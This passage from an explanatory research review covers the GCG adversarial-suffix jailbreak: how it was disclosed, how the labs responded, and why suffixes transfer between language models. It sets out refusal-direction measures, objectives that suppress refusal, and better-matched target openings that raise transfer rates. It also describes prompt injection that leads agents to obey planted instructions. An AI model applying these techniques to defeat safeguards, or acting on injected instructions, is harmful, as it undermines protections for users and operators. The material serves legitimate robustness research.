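Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. On the day the paper appeared, Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The researchers published their method, code and some of the suffixes, and held back others to limit misuse.

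On their project page, Zou and colleagues defend publishing the research in full. They argue that the method is simple, that similar techniques were already in the literature and that any dedicated team would have found it. They considered the extra harm small at the time because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. They expected the danger to grow as companies built systems that act without supervision, and wanted the weakness to be widely known before then. Matt Fredrikson, a member of the team, said in the press release that learning to mount such attacks is often the first step towards a strong defence.

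The argument from existing jailbreaks is fairly strong, since a chatbot user in 2023 had easier ways to get a harmful answer. The claim that anyone determined would have found the method is harder to assess. The paper asks why nobody had already done so, given how closely the method followed earlier techniques, and suggests that researchers had been working on simpler problems such as fooling text classifiers. Publishing working code also saves attackers the effort of rediscovering the method. A longer notice period might have reduced that risk, but probably not by much, because blocking a known string takes little time and nobody knew how to fix the underlying weakness.

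The companies replied publicly in general terms and described no specific changes. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Metz that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was more work to do. OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was consistently working on robustness. Google's spokesman said it had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them.

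Some indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI and Google changed their models after the test. *SmoothLLM*, published that October, reports an attempt to reproduce part of the transfer table. The results roughly matched on GPT-3.5 and both Claude models, but only partly on PaLM-2 and not on GPT-4. The paper suggests that OpenAI and Google had patched their models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same experiment, describes it as a single trial restricted by OpenAI's usage limits. It also reports that some attacks still worked on both GPT-4 and PaLM-2. A patch is plausible, but one trial cannot rule out ordinary variation between suffixes.

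In a December 2023 talk, Kolter said he thought the companies had done little more than block the exact string printed in a news article. He also believed that Anthropic had applied whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1, which had become much harder to attack. About two months before the talk, the attacks had temporarily stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer, then break off and refuse. He guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, but said he could not confirm this. He warned the audience that a suffix worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time, then tried it live, and it worked on the first attempt.

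HarmBench's results fit his view that OpenAI had made no lasting repair. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 24.5 to 2.8 per cent between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5, and from 11.3 to 2.6 per cent between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Over the same updates, the success rate of new suffixes transferred from open models rose slightly on GPT-3.5 and stayed at about 22 per cent on GPT-4. OpenAI had evidently become much better at stopping the jailbreaks that people were passing around, but not at stopping new suffixes.

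## Why suffixes transfer, and when they do not

GCG fits a suffix to one model's gradients, so it is not obvious why some suffixes also work on models with different weights. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The source model may have learned from the target's answers, models trained on similar text may pick up similar weaknesses, or many models may rely on a similar internal signal when they refuse. The third explanation has the most direct evidence, although much of it comes from tests within a single model. Transfer looks less general than it did in 2023. Suffixes from small open models still work on other weakly protected models, but they almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a 2026 test.

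### Three explanations and what they predict

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so Zou and colleagues described it as in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. If the same is true of chat models, suffixes optimized on Vicuna should work best on GPT-3.5, and suffixes optimized on a model trained on Claude's answers should work best on Claude. The low success rate of attacks on Claude 2 in 2023 might then mean only that nobody had tried suffixes from such a model.

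The second explanation also comes from research on images. A classifier can learn faint patterns that help it predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt. Suppose two companies train classifiers on separate collections of bread photographs, and the rye loaves in both happen to have a slightly bluish grain. Adding that grain to a photograph of a white loaf may fool both classifiers. Zou and colleagues noted that their suffixes sometimes worked on Bard and Claude, whose training probably differed greatly from Vicuna's. They suggested that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar sources. If this explanation is right, suffixes should transfer between different makers' models, and more so where the training data overlap more.

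According to the third explanation, a successful suffix weakens an internal signal that makes the model refuse. If many models have a similar signal, a suffix that weakens it strongly in one should often weaken it in others. Models with a strong signal should resist suffixes from any source.

The three explanations are compatible. The refusal-signal explanation describes what a suffix does inside a model, while distillation and similar training text could explain why two models react to it the same way.

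### Testing the distillation explanation

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on several sets of open models and compared how well they transferred to a group of closed ones. The suffixes found on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success rate. This fits the distillation explanation only loosely, because an average over all the closed models does not show whether the gain was on Claude. If the rate rose on every target, the Claude-tuned models may have been better sources of transferable suffixes in general. Zou and colleagues described testing distilled versions of Claude and GPT-4 as future work, so they evidently did not think the comparison had settled the question.

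In the 2023 results, suffixes optimized on Vicuna transferred fairly well to PaLM-2 but hardly at all to Claude, and neither model has a known link to Vicuna.

Llama 2-Chat makes a better test because Meta's account of its safety training describes answers and preferences from Meta's own annotators, not answers from ChatGPT. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50. A workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports that the best of the 50 suffixes made on Llama 2-Chat worked on 92 per cent of requests to that model (88 per cent in the later paper). The same set included suffixes that worked on 86 per cent of requests to Mistral, 56 per cent to Vicuna and 50 per cent to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though not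 necessarily the same suffix each time.

A suffix from a source model with no known training on ChatGPT's answers reached a 50 per cent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is good evidence that transfer does not require distillation. It is weaker evidence of how often suffixes transfer, because this suffix was the best of 50 for that target. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of suffixes were strong across many requests and models. This may explain why *SmoothLLM* reported no transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2 in either direction, since a test of typical suffixes could easily miss the few that transfer well.

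Huang and colleagues also found more evidence that GCG's single-request searches often miss strings that would work. On Llama 2-Chat, the 50 suffixes succeeded on only 34 per cent of the requests they were made for, and an average suffix did better on other requests than on its own. The results varied widely when they repeated the searches with ten random seeds. Even after ten runs, some requests produced more effective suffixes than others.

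*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly modified GCG to search for strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These strings succeeded on 57.3 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 18.7 per cent of requests to Vicuna. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested suffixes from three source models on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rates were 2 per cent for suffixes from Vicuna, 5 per cent for those from Qwen 2.5 and 14 per cent for those from Llama 3. If distillation were the main cause of transfer, the suffixes from Vicuna should have transferred best.

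OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times after Vicuna's makers collected its answers, so later versions may resemble Vicuna less than the version Zou and colleagues attacked did. Distillation could therefore have helped suffixes transfer in 2023 and stopped helping since, but it cannot account for the transfer from Llama 2-Chat.

### Measuring the refusal signal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested the third explanation in the most detail. It built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations strongly influences refusal. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

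The activations at one layer of a model form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Let $a(p)$ be that point at the end of request $p$. The refusal direction $v$ is the average over a set of harmful requests minus the average over a set of harmless ones:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(p_i^{\text{harmful}})-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a(p_j^{\text{harmless}})$$

Ball and colleagues then defined three measures. Refusal connectivity is how far a request points along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix, which is the dot product $a(p)\cdot v$. Suffix push is how much a suffix $s$ reduces that quantity:

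$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=a(p)\cdot v-a(p+s)\cdot v$$

Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all the other directions, at right angles to $v$.

Suppose a cookery model refuses requests for soup, and its activations are just two numbers. Soup requests average (5, 1) and other recipe requests average (1, 1), so the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0). A request for leek soup has activations of (6, 1). Its refusal connectivity is the dot product of these activations with the refusal direction, 6 × 4 = 24. Adding a suffix moves the activations to (2, 4) and lowers the dot product to 8, so the suffix push is 24 − 8 = 16. The second number rises from 1 to 4, so the orthogonal shift is 3.

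### What predicted success

Ball and colleagues used GCG on four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, to make 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. They then fitted a regression that predicts success from the three measures, while allowing for some requests being generally easier, and some suffixes generally more effective, than others.

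Most of this work concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues tested only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 results in each direction. The table gives the coefficients from the regression that includes all three measures. A positive coefficient means that a higher value of that measure goes with more success, and the scales are comparable within each column.

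| Measure | Llama 2-Chat | Vicuna | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.38 | −4.85 | −1.29 | −0.18 | −1.26 | −1.64 |
| Suffix push | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.05 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 |
| Orthogonal shift | −0.28 | −0.78 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

None of the coefficients in the last column is statistically significant, and neither is refusal connectivity for Llama 3.2 alone. All the others are.

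Suffix push mattered most on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. For an average request and suffix on Llama 2-Chat, the regression predicts success about 0.06 per cent of the time. The prediction rises to about 2 per cent if the push is one standard deviation above average, and to 44 per cent if it is two standard deviations above.

The role of orthogonal shift is less clear. On its own, it was associated with more success on all four models, but on Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna the association became negative once the regression also included suffix push. Suffixes that move the activations a long way probably tend to do so in every direction, so the positive association may have been due to suffix push.

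The meaning of the requests mattered little. Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix made for one request was more likely to work on a similar one. Similarity as measured by an independent model explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in success on each of the four models. The three measures and their interactions explained 59 per cent on Llama 2-Chat, but only 19 per cent on Llama 3.2.

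These results support the refusal-signal explanation well for transfer between requests, but there is much less evidence on transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 when they produced more push in Qwen 2.5, as the explanation predicts. So few suffixes from Qwen 2.5 succeeded on Llama 3.2 that the regression for that direction is barely informative.

Even a strong correlation leaves open why a suffix fitted to one model reduces refusal-related activity in another. It is not very surprising that this activity falls when a suffix stops a model from refusing.

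### Changing the signal on purpose

Ball and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether changing these measures changes the success rate. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways and compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in success. Higher connectivity went with less success, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for about 1 and 3 per cent of the variation. Some rewordings also made the request hypothetical, which could affect the answer in other ways.

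The second experiment changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push. At the best of six settings, the success rate over 20 requests rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, or from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 attempts. In a smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Giving either reward too much weight made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The effects are in the predicted direction but small in absolute terms, and the experiment did not test transfer to other models.

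Huang and colleagues tested this by giving GCG the additional objective of reducing the refusal signal in Llama 3. They chose the suffix that worked best on 50 AdvBench requests and tried it unchanged on 50 others. The table shows the success rates on closed models in per cent.

| Target | Suffix from ordinary GCG | Suffix that also suppresses the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 |
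| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 22 |

This is the best evidence for the third explanation, because a change aimed at the signal in Meta's model made the suffix far more effective on OpenAI's models. However, Huang and colleagues also changed the opening that the search aims for, and did not measure how much each change contributed to transfer. On Llama 3, the new opening accounted for at most 8 of the 56 points gained. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the suffix lowered a similar signal in GPT-3.5, because that would require the model's activations.

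Suffixes still transferred poorly to Llama 2-Chat. In a related test that used each suffix only on the request it was made for, the new objective raised the transfer rate of suffixes from Llama 3 from 12 to 82 per cent on Vicuna, but only from 0 to 8 per cent on Llama 2-Chat.

### Openings that do not suit the model

Yang and colleagues examined the target opening as a possible cause of poor transfer. GCG pushes the model towards exact wording, which they argued adds two unnecessary requirements. The forced opening may differ from how the model would naturally start a compliant answer, and the loss also covers later tokens that do little except fix the format. For example, Llama 3 tends to bold the heading of a first step, while Llama 2-Chat leaves it plain. A search that has to match such details may produce a suffix tailored to one model.

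The search used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 20 HarmBench requests, and the test of the resulting strings used HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The strings go before the request, so they are prefixes rather than suffixes. The table gives average success rates over three runs, in per cent.

| Target | Modified GCG | Fewer target tokens only | Better-matched opening only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
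| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.3 | 46.2 | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.7 | 21.2 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 32.3 | 24.3 | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.7 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Average | 20.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

Average transfer rose from 20.5 to 49.9 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from the better-matched opening. Loosening the target by counting fewer of its tokens did not help on its own, but it raised the average from 44.8 to 50.3 per cent when Llama 3 was the source and the opening already matched.

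Some of the improvement may come from the readable text that Yang and colleagues added to the prompt to match the opening, rather than from the string that the search found. Any capable model can understand such text. They do not report how well it works without the optimised string.

The averages also hide large differences between target models. With both changes, the attack succeeded on 67 to 82 per cent of requests to four of the models and on less than 17 per cent to the other three. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well to models with weaker defences than the source and badly to those with comparable or stronger ones. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry, with suffixes from Llama 3.2 working better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse. The refusal-signal explanation predicts this pattern, since a push strong enough to overcome a firm refusal should also overcome a weak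 one. Similar training text alone would not make transfer easier in one direction than the other.

Some suffixes fail to transfer without triggering a refusal. In one example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna both responded to an ordinary GCG prompt by saying the text was hard to understand.

### Evidence against general transfer

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested newer closed models against a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. For example, an agent that checks a calendar might find an entry telling it to email a stranger. Hofer and colleagues used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to find strings to put before and after such instructions. They then tried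 the strings unchanged on seven other models, using 20 pairs of user task and injected task for which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The success rates are in per cent.

| Target | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
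| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect on other Qwen models up to almost 60 times the size of the source model, but they nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other closed models do, though they do not investigate why. The family pattern fits the second explanation, because models from one developer are likely to have much of their training data in common. The pattern doesn't rule out the third, because those models probably share safety training methods as well.

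Du and colleagues report that transfer failed even more sharply between two versions of the same model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Vicuna with a small add-on designed to mislead suffix searches. Suffixes found on each original model often succeeded on that model but never on its fine-tuned version.

The result shows that a developer can deliberately block transferred suffixes with fine-tuning designed to defeat them. Du and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning of this kind fundamentally changes which suffixes work. They did not test a version fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose, so the result does not show that suffixes stop working whenever someone fine-tunes a model.

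Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as defeated if its suffix contains certain marker tokens that would let the developer trace it, even if the answer is harmful. When they searched directly on the protected models with Yang and colleagues' method, they got 91 harmful answers, all of which counted as traced. This rule probably does not explain the zeros for transferred suffixes, because Du and colleagues describe the suffixes from the original models as untraceable.

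### Models, defences or tasks?

In 2023, single suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4. By 2026, strings from Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5. The tests differ in many ways, so the drop could have several causes.

The task is clearly one of them. Zou and colleagues needed only a reasonable attempt to comply, whereas an injected agent has to carry out the right action with the right details. Safety training also doesn't teach a model to refuse to send an email. The agent has to take orders from the wrong source, and weakening a refusal signal may not make it do so. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence against the third explanation. The task can't explain everything, though, because the same strings succeeded on the same tasks 22 to 36 per cent of the time with the larger Qwen models.

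Differences between the target models seem to matter more. Yang and colleagues used the same strings, requests and judging for every target, yet modified GCG succeeded more than eight times as often on GPT-3.5 Turbo as on GPT-4 Turbo. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP, the rewriting attack, directly on GPT-5, it succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts, compared with about 45 per cent on Qwen3-4B. So a transfer to GPT-5 may fail more because GPT-5 is hard to attack by any route than because the string came from another model.

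Some attacks could still transfer from a small open model to much stronger closed ones in 2025, even though plain GCG suffixes mostly did not. Huang and colleagues combined their refusal-suppressing aim with the AutoDAN method that starts from human-written jailbreaks. Their best prompt, made on Llama 3, worked on 76 per cent of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o and 66 per cent to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. These prompts contain much ordinary language, which other models can follow more easily than gibberish.

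The effect of added defences on transfer is the hardest to judge. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's service for its o1 models rejected some prompts before they reached the model. Du and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can block suffixes, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic uses that method.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the tests. Yang and colleagues report that their method, with Llama 3 as the source model, succeeded on 72.2 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Du and colleagues report 14 per cent for the same method and source model. They took their requests from JailbreakBench instead of HarmBench and used GPT-4o as the judge, and they may have tested a different version of GPT-3.5. With a gap that large, figures from different papers cannot establish a trend.

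The target models' own resistance probably explains most of the decline for ordinary jailbreak suffixes, while the change of task accounts for an unknown share of the very low 2026 figures. Only the companies that own the models could run a cleaner test, which would try the same suffixes and requests on successive versions of a closed model with its filters switched off.
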